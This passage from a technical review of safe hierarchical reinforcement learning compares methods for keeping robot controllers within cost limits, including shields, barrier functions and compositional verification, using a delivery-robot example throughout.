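Suppose a cost critic has learned from 500 runs of DETOUR with a violation rate of 1%. Further training makes DETOUR faster but raises its violation rate to 4%. After another 500 runs, the average over all the data is 2.5%, so with a limit of 0.03 violations per delivery, the controller would keep choosing DETOUR although it now breaks the limit. The opposite error can last longer, because if SHORT improves from 5% to 1% after the controller has stopped choosing it, there are no new runs to correct the old estimate.

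A common remedy is to relabel old data as if the controller's subgoal had been the place the robot actually reached. Liu and Jing (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* that this works only if the reward doesn't depend on the path. Two low-level policies might reach the same place after collecting rewards of 1 and 10, so one policy's return is a poor estimate of the other's. Safety costs have the same problem, since one robot may reach a doorway through an empty aisle and another through an occupied one.

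HIRO, an earlier method, relabels each run with a subgoal that would make the current low-level policy likely to repeat the recorded actions, so the controller's original subgoal gets no direct update. Liu and Jing instead update values at every low-level step and give the critic the number of steps remaining before the controller's next choice. Old steps remain valid data because the effect of a single motor command doesn't change as the policies learn.

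In a task where a simulated four-legged robot must both walk and move an object, their method succeeded in 32.8% of tests and HIRO in 9.6% after the same amount of experience. In a similar task the figures were 14% and 0%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the difference may not be real. The method estimates task rewards. A cost critic could use the same kind of update, since costs also add up step by step, but the experiments didn't include one.

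Training the levels separately is simpler. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a common approach in which a high-level policy chooses sub-policies at random while they learn, and a new controller then learns to use the trained sub-policies. Ascari and colleagues, whose method shields the controller from risky choices, also start with trained sub-policies, each of which drives to the next intersection in one direction.

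Freezing the sub-policies fixes their behaviour, but their violation rates may later differ from those measured during training. A DETOUR trained from random starting points may be less safe if the controller mostly uses it at the busiest time of day. A designer should therefore measure the rates again with the finished controller.

### A search that enforces the limit

Lu and colleagues' method, CoSHRL, does not split the limit. A low-level policy learns to travel between nearby points, and critics learn the distribution of costs for each trip. A search then plans a route to a distant goal through a series of waypoints and checks the route's total cost against the limit.

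The search needs whole distributions because it can limit CVaR, a worst-case average, and adding the CVaRs of a route's legs doesn't generally give the CVaR of the route. Suppose a route has two independent legs, each with a 5% chance of a violation. Each leg averages one violation in its worst 5% of runs, but the route averages 1.05 rather than two, because both legs go wrong together in only 0.25% of runs. CoSHRL gets the correct figure by convolution, which combines the distributions of independent costs into the distribution of their sum.

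The search adapts RRT\*, a standard route-planning algorithm that grows a tree of possible routes from the starting point:

1. It picks a random new point near the existing tree.
2. It looks for the nearby point that gives the shortest route to the new one.
3. It combines the cost distributions along that route and accepts the connection only if the chosen measure of cost stays within the limit.
4. It checks whether the new point shortens the routes to its neighbours, and reconnects them if the cost still allows it.

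Lu and colleagues prove that, as the number of sampled points grows, the search finds the best route within the limit with probability 1. Any route it returns sooner also meets the limit. Both results depend on accurate estimates from the low level.

The agent was tested with cost limits of 4, 7 and 10 in a maze where each step in a hazardous area had a cost of 1. It reached the goal in nearly every run and exceeded the limit in 4%, 6% and 6% of runs. Two constrained methods without a hierarchy almost never reached the goal. The same low-level policy worked for all three limits because a new limit changes only the search, whereas a controller trained with a multiplier would need more training for each new limit.

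In another test, each step in the hazard had a random cost of 0, 1 or 2, and the limit of 10 applied to the average cost over the worst 90%, 50% or 10% of runs.

| Share of worst runs limited | Average cost over that share | Runs with a cost above 10 | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.47 | 16% | 47.8 |
| 50% | 9.20 | 11% | 48.6 |
| 10% | 12.11 | 7% | 48.6 |

The strictest setting exceeded its limit, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the critic's approximation of the cost distribution. It still had the fewest runs with a cost above 10, and its paths were less than one step longer than those of the most lenient setting. SORB, an earlier planner that ignores costs, exceeded 10 in 30.5% of runs.

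The method also worked from camera images in a simulated building, where the agent reached its goal in more than 95% of runs. With a limit of zero, which amounts to a ban, the agent still entered the hazard in 2% of runs.

The method can still fail in several ways. Convolution assumes that the costs of different legs are independent. If both legs in the earlier example have violations on the same busy days, the worst 5% of runs average two violations, almost twice the search's estimate. The low-level policy also learns the shortest path between waypoints, regardless of cost, so it may cut through a hazard that a slightly longer path would avoid. The search can change only the waypoints. Finally, the low-level policy must nearly always reach its waypoint. If it wrongly estimates that a place is unreachable, the search may find no route to the goal.

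### Adding past cost to future cost

Pankayaraj and Varakantham also enforce the limit only at the upper level, but with a learned controller instead of a search. Their method, HiLiTE, uses two cost critics. The usual forward critic estimates the cost from the current state to the end of the run. A backward critic estimates the average cost that the agent has built up by the time it reaches that state. At each of the controller's decisions, the method requires

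past cost + future cost − cost of the current sub-policy run ≤ C

where C is the cost limit for the whole run. The subtraction is there because both critics count the current sub-policy run.

Suppose the delivery robot has taken DETOUR four times, at an average total cost of 0.04, and one delivery remains. If the limit is 0.06, the controller can choose DETOUR again, which would bring the total to 0.05, but not SHORT, which would bring it to 0.09. It never had to assign each delivery a share of the limit in advance.

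Pankayaraj and Varakantham prove that the backward critic can still learn from ordinary runs when a controller's sub-policies take varying amounts of time. Their proof assumes that every sub-policy run ends after finitely many steps and that the sub-policies' starting states come from a fixed distribution. It also assumes fixed policies, so both critics can be out of date while either level is learning.

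The low level has no cost limit of its own. It receives a reward only for reaching its subgoal, minus a fixed weight times the expected cost. This removes the incentive to hover near the subgoal, but the designer again has to find a penalty weight that is neither too small nor too large.

The main tests used grid worlds where each step onto a pit added 10 to a total that had to stay within a limit. In a four-room grid with a limit of 30, HiLiTE earned as much as an unconstrained hierarchical agent and stayed within the limit, which neither of the two constrained methods without a hierarchy managed. In a second grid, reaching the goal earned 5,000 with a key and 1,000 without it. All three constrained methods met limits of 60 and 90, but HiLiTE earned much more than the other two. These limits allow several pits per run, so the tests provide little evidence about very rare violations.

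HiLiTE's main weakness is that the backward critic gives an average. A robot that has already committed a violation in this round gets the same estimate as one that hasn't, unless the state records the violation. The method can therefore keep the average over many rounds within the limit, but it won't make the robot more careful after a violation. *Saute RL* addresses this by putting the actual remaining budget in the state.

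### Safety terms at both levels

Even if the controller chooses a safe subgoal, the sub-policy can violate the constraint on the way there. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* therefore trains both levels to avoid costs. In its method, ITES, the high level sets a new subgoal every k steps.

Two safety terms affect the choice of subgoal. The first is a cost model's prediction of how likely the subgoal itself is to be safe, with a fixed weight. On its own, this term led the high level to pick safe places that the low level couldn't easily reach, such as a spot behind an obstacle. The method therefore adds a second term, the high-level cost critic's estimate, weighted by a multiplier.

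The low level learns using a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. During training, the world model simulates the low level's policy for a random number of steps, fewer than k, and the cost model evaluates the final state. Checking every simulated step made training less stable, partly because the world model's errors build up. The low level's safety term also has a fixed weight.

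The main tests were two mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, where each step near a wall had a cost of 1, and a task in which a robot arm pushed an object past a hazardous area. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Task | Cost limit | ITES: success | ITES: cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 ± 17.3 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 ± 16.5 |
| Robot arm | 25 | 42% | 12.8 ± 0.9 |

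The six methods without a hierarchy rarely succeeded. In the C-shaped maze, three never reached the goal, and their costs were low mainly because the robot stood still. The most successful method reached the goal in 38% of episodes, but its average cost was 83.6, more than three times the limit. On the other two tasks, none succeeded more than 5% of the time.

ITES met every limit on average. But in the C-shaped maze, the spread is larger than the mean and reaches well above the limit of 25, so some individual results probably exceeded it. In the W-shaped maze, the robot averaged 183 steps near a wall in episodes of at most 500 steps, which was within the limit.

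The researchers also removed the safety terms from one level at a time in the C-shaped maze. Safety terms at the high level alone reduced the cost substantially. Adding them at the low level reduced it further and made it less variable, because the robot committed fewer violations on its way to safe subgoals. This is the most direct evidence that neither level should handle safety alone, though it comes from a single maze.

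The multiplier is updated by comparing the limit with the discounted cost from the current state onwards, which leaves out the cost the robot has already accumulated. HiLiTE's backward critic avoids this weakness. A robot with an accumulated cost of 20 and an expected further cost of 20 passes a limit of 25, although its total will be 40. Estimates from the start of the run would include more of the total cost, but those from later states would push the multiplier down again. A designer could correct this by adding the past cost to the estimate and removing the discounting.

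### Leaving the constraint to the sub-policies

The lower level can also enforce the constraint alone. *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann, 2023) separates planning from control and applies the constraint only to control. In simulation, the hierarchical system met its safety constraints and maintained its performance, even where a single-level policy performed worse when it prioritized safety.

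*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) uses a fixed low-level controller to handle safety. The high level can therefore train as if it had no constraint, and the low level's response to each choice doesn't change during training. This works well if the controller can keep the robot safe whatever the high level chooses. It wouldn't help with SHORT and DETOUR, which both carry some risk.

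*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) gives the most complete theory of how separately trained sub-policies work together. The designer divides the environment into blocks, such as rooms, and supplies a simplified model in which the controller moves from block to block. For each move, the model sets targets for the reward collected inside the block and for the discounted probability of leaving through each exit. Each sub-policy then learns to solve its own constrained problem, maximising its reward in the block subject to a minimum value for each exit probability.

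If every sub-policy comes close enough to its targets, the return of the whole system falls short of the model's prediction by at most

α/(1 − γ)² + βn/((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄))

Here n is the number of blocks, γ is the ordinary discount factor, and γ̄ is the discount factor in the controller's model, which is no larger than γ. The tolerances α and β are the largest allowed shortfalls in reward and in discounted exit probability, each multiplied by 1 − γ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step.

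Small shortfalls can add up to a large loss. With ten blocks, γ = 0.99 and γ̄ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 100. If every sub-policy meets its reward target but falls short of its exit probabilities by 0.001, the bound on the loss is 10. If the shortfall is 0.1, the bound is 1,000, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the highest possible return.

The bound compares the system with the controller's model, so the system could meet it trivially if the model were pessimistic. To show that the system is also close to the best possible policy, Cipollone and colleagues require an optimistic model, whose targets are at least as good as anything a sub-policy could achieve. Their algorithm, RARL, trains each sub-policy with a constrained learner and then keeps it fixed. If the sub-policy earns much less than the model predicted, RARL lowers the predicted reward and the controller plans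 again.

They prove that RARL learns a near-optimal policy after a number of episodes that grows only polynomially, under three assumptions:

- The constrained learner reliably finds a nearly optimal policy that nearly meets its constraints.
- The model is optimistic and its exit probabilities are achievable, although its rewards may be far too high.
- A finished sub-policy still meets its targets after other sub-policies change where the robot enters its block.

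The last assumption can fail even in a simple grid. In an example with γ = 0.95, a robot needs 11 steps to reach an exit from one entrance and 21 from another, which gives discounted exit probabilities of about 0.57 and 0.34. A target of 0.6 with a tolerance of 0.09 is achievable from the first entrance but not from the second. A sub-policy trained mostly from the nearer entrance would miss its target if the robot later began using the other one. The paper contains no experiments, so how often this happens in practice is unknown.

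The constraints in this theory apply to exits, not safety. A designer could treat an occupied aisle as a separate block, so that entering it counts as leaving through the wrong exit. But discounting penalizes slow exits as well as wrong ones, so a faster sub-policy can take the wrong exit more often. With γ = 0.99 and a required discounted exit probability of 0.7, a 30-step sub-policy has to leave through the right exit on about 95% of runs, while a 10-step sub-policy has to do so on only about 77%. The 10-step sub-policy could therefore enter the occupied aisle on up to 23% of runs and still meet its constraint. An undiscounted cost limit for each block would prevent this, but the designer would have to divide the limit for the whole run among the blocks without knowing how many the robot will cross.

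## Can unsafe sub-policies be blocked instead of penalised?

A shield can block an unsafe sub-policy before the robot carries it out, so the robot doesn't have to break the constraint to learn not to. This works well when a sub-policy is almost certain to break the constraint and a safe alternative exists. It works less well for the delivery robot, whose routes differ in risk by only a few percentage points, so the designer still has to choose a cut-off or a penalty.

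### Removing a choice or making it less likely

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a temporal-logic specification and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can either offer the agent only safe actions or replace an unsafe action with a safe one after the agent chooses. Replacement also works on a policy that is already trained.

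The shield has to account for the later effects of an action. In one example, an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. Once open, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres flow in each second. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A sub-policy that the controller can't interrupt is similar, because the shield has to allow for its full duration before it starts.

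This shield treats every action as either safe or unsafe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, make risky actions less likely instead. If p(a) is the probability that action a is safe and π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses it, the shielded policy is

π⁺(a) = p(a)π(a) / Σ p(b)π(b)

where the sum covers all the available actions b. In their driving example, the sensors put the chance of an obstacle ahead at 80%, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Reweighting makes the car accelerate less often but doesn't stop it from doing so. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this as an advantage under soft constraints, because agents can learn from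 the occasional unsafe action. Under a ban, each of those actions is a violation.

### Probabilistic Option Shielding

The shield from Yang and colleagues usually looks only one step ahead. Ascari and colleagues extended it to whole sub-policies. They define the safety of sub-policy o from state s as

P(safe | s, o) = E[ p₀ × p₁ × … × p_(T−1) ]

where pₜ is the probability that step t is safe and T is the number of steps the sub-policy runs. A sub-policy that runs for 10 steps, each safe with probability 0.995, has a safety of about 0.951, close to SHORT's 0.95.

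Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the risks at different steps of a run are independent. Suppose the robot spends ten steps in an aisle, and at each step its sensors give a 5% chance that the same person is there. The chance that the aisle is empty is 95%, but multiplying 95% across the ten steps gives about 60%. Repeated uncertainty about one danger can therefore make a long sub-policy look much riskier than it is.

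Calculating the average directly would require a model of the environment. The method avoids this by separating out one step at a time:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ p(s, a) × (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P(safe | s′, o)) ]

Here β(s′) is the probability that the sub-policy ends in the next state s′. Suppose the next step is safe with probability 0.99 and the sub-policy then ends with probability 0.2. If it continues, the rest of the run is safe with probability 0.9. The safety is then 0.99 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.911.

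A safety critic learns these values from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate part of the way towards the value the equation gives for the observed step. With a step size of 0.1, an old estimate of 0.95 becomes about 0.946. Ascari and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution if every sub-policy ends within a fixed number of steps.

The equation contains no discount factor, so a violation at the end of a long sub-policy counts in full. The solution also doesn't depend on how often the controller chooses each sub-policy, so a designer can train the critic beforehand on data from any controller. The critic's estimates go out of date if the sub-policies keep learning.

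The controller then reweights sub-policies in the same way, choosing each with probability proportional to its original probability times its safety.

#### The effect on SHORT and DETOUR

In the first version of the delivery example, SHORT has a safety of 0.95 and DETOUR has a safety of 1. A controller that would have chosen them equally often now takes SHORT on 48.7% of runs, and its violations fall from 25 to about 24 per 1,000 deliveries. In the second version, where DETOUR's safety is 0.99, the controller takes SHORT on 49.0% of runs.

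Training can undo even this small change. The controller learns from the returns it gets with the shield in place, and SHORT still returns 9, compared with 7 for DETOUR. If the controller raises its own probability of SHORT to 99%, the shield lowers it only to 98.9%. At 100%, the shield has no effect, so the best-scoring controller still takes SHORT every time and commits 50 violations per 1,000 deliveries.

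To block SHORT, the designer needs a cut-off. If the specification allows a violation on at most 2% of runs, the controller can discard every sub-policy whose safety is below 0.98. This removes SHORT and keeps DETOUR in both versions. The critic then has to be accurate to within about one percentage point, because an estimate of 0.975 for DETOUR would remove it too and leave only WAIT.

#### Results in LogiCity

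Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal, and each of its four sub-policies drives it to the next intersection in one direction. In about half of the runs, it is school time and pedestrians block the shortest route. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal, breaks a safety rule or runs out of time.

The experiments used two maps. The larger map, 43 cells on each side, also has a military zone that the agent must never enter, so the safe route during school time is a long detour. The smaller map, 23 cells on each side, has no such zone, but at each step the agent has a 30% chance of repeating its previous move, so it may fail to stop or turn in time.

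The study compared the shield with five alternatives:

- PPO choosing single moves
- PPO choosing single moves with the one-step shield from Yang and colleagues
- A controller choosing sub-policies with no safety mechanism
- The same controller with a penalty
- The same controller with a multiplier

Each method was trained in ten runs of 500,000 steps, each with a different random seed. Apart from shielding, only the controller with no safety mechanism and the one with a multiplier consistently reached the goal on the large map. A shield whose critic learned during training also solved the task, with 87% fewer violations than the unprotected controller and 83% fewer than the one with a multiplier. A shield whose critic was trained beforehand had almost no violations.

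On the smaller map, every method learned a nearly optimal route. The table shows how far the shield reduced violations there.

| Compared with | Critic trained beforehand | Critic learned during training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| One-step shield on single moves | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

The one-step shield checks only the neighbouring cells, which can be too late when the agent may be forced to repeat its last move.

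Reweighting had a much larger effect here than on SHORT because the sensors were noiseless, so each step was either safe or unsafe. A sub-policy that drives into pedestrians has a safety near zero, and multiplying its probability by that value almost removes it.

#### The penalty and multiplier sweeps

On the large map, the penalised controller never reached the goal with any of the six penalties that Ascari and colleagues tried, from −0.1 to −1.0, so its failure wasn't due to one badly chosen penalty. It still committed an average of 139 to 147 violations over five training runs for each penalty. A safe route to the goal exists, so the controller seems to have stopped exploring before it found one. On the smaller map, all six penalties led to good returns, with 94 to 112 violations.

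For the multiplier, they tried 16 combinations of cost limit and step size, with three training runs for each. These are the results on the large map with a cost limit of 0.05:

| Multiplier step size | Average return | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 828 |
| 0.02 (selected) | 0.60 | 773 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 339 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 211 |

Adjusting the multiplier faster reduced violations, but the controller then rarely or never reached the goal. The selected setting had the fewest violations among those that solved the task. An 83% reduction from 773 would leave about 130 violations, so the shielded controller solved the task with roughly as many violations as the penalised controllers that never reached the goal.

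These results depend on correct safety rules, error-free sensors and sub-policies supplied in advance. No penalty was larger than the goal reward, although the worst-case bounds would require much larger ones. A penalty of −0.1 already stopped progress on the large map, so a larger constant penalty probably wouldn't have helped there, but one that rose gradually from zero might have.

### Sub-policies with built-in constraints

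A designer can also build the safety mechanism into the sub-policies, so that every choice open to the controller is meant to be safe. In *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) gave a learned controller nine driving sub-policies. Each plans a path under safety constraints for a different target speed, and the controller picks one every second. The researchers ran 100 test episodes on each of two maps built from recorded traffic.

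| Choice of sub-policy | Intersection: collisions | Intersection: finished in time | Roundabout: collisions | Roundabout: finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 10% | 85% | 8% | 91% |
| Always 3 m/s | 7% | 24% | 5% | 17% |
| Always 9 m/s | 59% | 9% | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 36% | 17% | 32% | 28% |

The learned controller finished far more often than the slow sub-policy, and their collision rates were similar given the size of the test. But it still crashed in one run out of ten, so blocking did not guarantee safety. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a sub-policy with a high target speed will drive less safely to maintain that speed, and they still gave the controller a negative reward when a collision ended the run. The other cars replayed recorded movements and couldn't react, which may explain some of the collisions.

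#### Barrier functions and constraint manifolds

A control barrier function measures how far a system is inside a known safe region and limits how quickly it may approach the edge. For example, the speed limit for a robot approaching an occupied aisle h metres away might be 0.5h metres per second, which is 2 m/s at 4 metres and 0.5 m/s at 1 metre. At every step, a filter finds the permitted command closest to the one the sub-policy proposed, usually by solving a small optimisation problem.

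*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* replaces that optimisation with a direct formula. For each constraint h ≤ 0, it adds a non-negative variable μ and requires h + μ = 0. The fixed low-level controller permits only movements that keep this sum at zero, so h can't become positive. Training took 8 to 10 hours, compared with more than five days for a barrier-function version on the same hardware.

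Across six simulated tasks, between 98.6% and 99.9% of agents stayed safe for the whole run. The paper attributes the remaining violations to discrete time steps, limited sensing and a controller that considers only the nearest neighbours. Its proof assumes continuous time and that the number of constraints at their limit at once never exceeds the number of directions the agent can control independently. An agent moving on a flat floor has two such directions, so the guarantee would not cover a robot hemmed in by three people.

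#### Blending with a safe controller

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, introduce AutoSafe, which blends each learned command with one from a safe controller:

command = (1 − λ) × learned command + λ × safe command

The weight λ is 0 well inside the safe region and 1 at its edge. The system learns how sharply it rises in between. Halfway to the edge, for example, λ is 0.38 with a sharpness of 1 and 0.08 with a sharpness of 5. Blending also shrinks the random variation the learner uses to explore, so the system explores less as it nears the edge.

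The table shows average violations over five training runs. The tasks are balancing a pole, controlling insulin doses, flying a quadrotor and making a four-legged robot walk.

| Method | Pole | Insulin | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Multiplier | 99 | 24 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| Barrier function | 44 | 13 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Abrupt switch to the safe controller | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
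| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the four-legged robot, the barrier-function filter led to nine times as many violations as using no safety mechanism, so a filter that works on one task can fail badly on another. AutoSafe also ran on a physical cart-pole, where it kept the system safe while the policy improved.

Blending suits motor commands but not the choice of sub-policy, because a robot can't take 60% of SHORT and 40% of DETOUR on the same run. Even with motor commands, the average of two safe ones can be dangerous. If a robot can pass a person on the left or on the right, averaging the two commands can steer it straight into the person.

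### What blocking does to learning

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that blocking unsafe actions need not reduce the return a learner eventually achieves. The theorem requires a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it could take the agent out of the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. With such a filter, an algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment finds one as good as the best policy that never fails.

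In the first version of the delivery example, a perfect filter blocks SHORT, and the controller learns to take DETOUR. In the second version, the filter also blocks DETOUR, so the robot never delivers anything, even though the theorem still holds.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then come to a safe stop. It prevented every violation during training on both tasks, in all five runs, and final returns were at least as high as without the filter. The other filter used a learned estimate of safety and let some violations through, but fewer than occurred with CPO or no filter.

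Cao and colleagues found that abrupt blocking can harm learning. In one test, the safe controller steered a cart towards the centre of its track while the task rewarded a position up to 0.2 metres away. With abrupt switching, the number of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the critic's errors grew rapidly. On the quadrotor, abrupt switching earned an average return of 17.5, compared with 741 for AutoSafe. These results don't contradict the theorem, which assumes a perfect filter and a learner that converges. Cao and colleagues used a neural network with limited training and a filter that stepped in earlier than necessary.

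One difficulty with blocking is what *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls action aliasing, in which a filter replaces many unsafe actions with the same safe one. If a shield replaces SHORT with DETOUR, the critic learns a value of 7 for both, so training doesn't discourage the controller from proposing SHORT. This is harmless until someone switches the shield off. If there are only a few sub-policies, the designer can avoid the problem by removing SHORT from the list before the controller chooses.

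The learning rule also has to account for the removal. Yang and colleagues point out that a standard actor update assumes the agent sampled its choice from its own policy, although the choice came from the shielded one. Suppose DETOUR is the only sub-policy left. The robot takes it whatever the controller prefers, so the result doesn't show which choice is better. An update based on the original policy would change the controller's preferences anyway, while one based on the shielded policy would leave them unchanged.

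A shield works better when it is in place from the start of training. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents that trained with a shield outperformed agents that received one afterwards, whose strategies could conflict with it. For example, if a shield replaces SHORT with WAIT, a controller that has already settled on SHORT will stop delivering, while one that trains with the shield can learn to take DETOUR. Blocking can also speed up learning. In one simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shielded car learned faster than the unshielded one and never crashed.

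### When every choice is blocked

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one action available. It blocks violations and any action that could lead to a state with no safe action left. The proof depends on an accurate model and a safe starting state.

A learned safety critic offers no such assurance, and reweighting only compares the available sub-policies with each other. If two sub-policies have safeties of 0.02 and 0.01 and the controller would otherwise choose them equally often, reweighting makes it choose the safer one on two-thirds of runs, but it still violates a constraint on more than 98% of all runs. If every safety is exactly zero, the formula divides by zero. A designer should therefore combine reweighting with a minimum safety level and an always-available fallback such as WAIT.

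The fallback has to be safe in the states where the controller will use it. Stopping was safe for the simulated car among fixed obstacles, but it may not be for a car on a motorway. A safe system can also get stuck. In the constraint-manifold experiments, agents with the safe low-level controller but no learned high-level policy often blocked each other. On one drone task, adding the high-level policy raised the success rate from 43% to 94%, while the share of agents that stayed safe hardly changed.

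A shield that acts only when the controller chooses a sub-policy can also rely on an outdated safety estimate. If someone walks into an aisle on step 15 of DETOUR, the estimate from step 0 no longer applies. Ascari and colleagues use the safety critic only when the controller chooses, but the critic produces an estimate for every state along the way, so a designer could check it at each step and interrupt the sub-policy when the estimate falls too low.

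### Is a penalty still useful beside a shield?

When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the training program can either penalise the agent for proposing it or give the agent the reward the replacement earned. Alshiekh and colleagues tried both in a grid with a moving opponent. The only agent that found the best route received no penalties and gave the shield a ranked list of three actions to choose from. Penalties are therefore unnecessary with a shield that blocks reliably, and they can make the result worse. They also don't make it safe to remove the shield after training, because the policy may still propose unsafe actions.

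A penalty matters more when the shield only makes risky choices less likely. Yang and colleagues add a safety loss, −log P, where P is the probability that the shielded policy acts safely. In their experiments, neither the shield nor the loss was enough alone. The designer must also choose the loss's weight, α. For the delivery robot, always taking DETOUR becomes the best policy only when α is above 40 in the first version and above about 49.5 in the second. These thresholds are almost exactly the penalties the robot needs without a shield.

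If a cut-off removes SHORT, the robot prefers DETOUR to WAIT without any penalty. In the second version, adding a penalty above 700 would again leave every parcel undelivered.

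## How can anyone check that the trained controller meets its specification?

A controller's average return doesn't show how often it breaks its specification. With a penalty of 40 in the first version of the delivery example, SHORT and DETOUR score the same, but only SHORT commits violations. Anyone checking the controller has to count violations or prove a limit on them. Counting works for any controller but takes a great many runs when violations are rare. A proof can cover untested situations, but it depends on a model of the environment.

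### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a finished controller makes n independent test runs without a violation. If its true violation rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Testers can run the controller 299 times independently and accept it only if no run violates a constraint. A controller with a violation rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time.

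| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Showing with 95% confidence that a controller violates a constraint in less than a fraction p of runs takes roughly 3/p independent runs with no violations. A robot that makes 100 deliveries a day would finish the test for a 1% violation rate in three days, but the test for a rate of one in a million would take 82 years.

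A test can allow some violations if it uses more runs. A tester can also rule out a rate of 1% with 473 runs and at most one violation, or with 628 runs and at most two. Allowing violations helps when the controller's true rate is low but not zero. In the second version of the delivery example, DETOUR has a violation rate of 1%, so it meets a specification that allows 2%. Passing a test of 149 runs with no violations would rule out a rate of 2%, but DETOUR would pass that test only 22% of the time. A test of 1,000 runs that allows up to 12 violations gives the same confidence, and DETOUR would pass it about 79% of the time.

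The tester has to fix the number of runs and the number of violations allowed in advance. Retraining until some version passes also weakens the test. A controller with a true violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a violation. If the designer retrains it 14 times without improving it and tests each version, the chance that at least one passes is 51%.

#### Runs that resemble the job

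The calculation applies only to the test conditions. Suppose a controller never violates a constraint when the building is quiet but does so on 10% of runs when it is busy. If 2% of the test runs take place in busy periods, the violation rate in the test is 0.2%, and the controller has a 55% chance of completing 299 clean runs. In a building that is busy 30% of the time, the same controller would violate a constraint on 3% of its runs.

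A better test treats each condition separately. 299 clean runs in busy periods would support a violation rate below 1% in those periods, even if busy periods are rare. The tester still has to think of the conditions that matter. If no test run includes a trolley parked in front of the robot's sensor, the results give no information about that case.

The formula also assumes independent runs, so runs under shared conditions provide less evidence than it implies. If the same few people are in the building all afternoon, 299 runs that afternoon are not 299 independent samples of how people walk. The result applies only to the tested controller, because more training, a different shield cut-off or a switch from sampling actions to always taking the most likely one can change the violation rate.

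### Checking sub-policies separately

Repeating a long test for every new combination of sub-policies is slow. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) proposed testing each sub-policy by itself and calculating a success probability for the whole system. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) added a full proof, agents that see only images of their surroundings, and tests that reuse sub-policies in new layouts.

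Each sub-policy has entry conditions, which are the states where it may start, and exit conditions, which are the states it must reach within a time limit. If any of one sub-policy's exit states are among another's entry states, all of them must be. Otherwise, the first sub-policy could finish successfully in a state where the second isn't allowed to start.

The high-level model is a small Markov decision process built from these conditions. It has one state for each group of situations in which the same sub-policies can start, plus a goal state and a failure state. Choosing sub-policy c leads to its exit with probability p_c and to the failure state with probability 1 − p_c. A standard planning algorithm can find the choices that maximize the probability of reaching the goal.

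The main theorem requires each sub-policy to reach its exit in time with probability at least p_c from every one of its entry states. For any way of choosing among the sub-policies, it then follows that

P(real system reaches the goal) ≥ P(high-level model reaches the goal)

The proof considers each sequence of sub-policies that reaches the goal. Each sub-policy succeeds with probability at least p_c wherever the previous one ended, so the real probability of the sequence is at least the product in the model. Summing over all successful sequences shows that the real probability of reaching the goal is at least the model's value. It may be higher because p_c describes the worst entry state, and the system may often start a sub-policy from a better one.

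Suppose a delivery requires five sub-policies in sequence and the specification demands a success probability of 0.95. If all five have the same target, each must succeed with probability

0.95^(1/5) ≈ 0.990

If each of the five sub-policies reached only 0.95, the bound for the whole delivery would be 0.77. If one sub-policy can't do better than 0.97, the other four need about 0.995 each to bring the bound up to 0.95. If one can't do better than 0.94, the bound stays below 0.95 however much the others improve.

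This calculation bounds violations only if a sub-policy that commits one counts as having failed. The 5% upper limit then applies to violations and late deliveries together. If the specification allows violations on only 2% of runs, the designer can measure each sub-policy's violation rate separately and check that the rates add up to at most 2%.

#### Revising the targets during training

The designer doesn't have to choose the targets by hand. The algorithm from Neary and colleagues repeats these steps:

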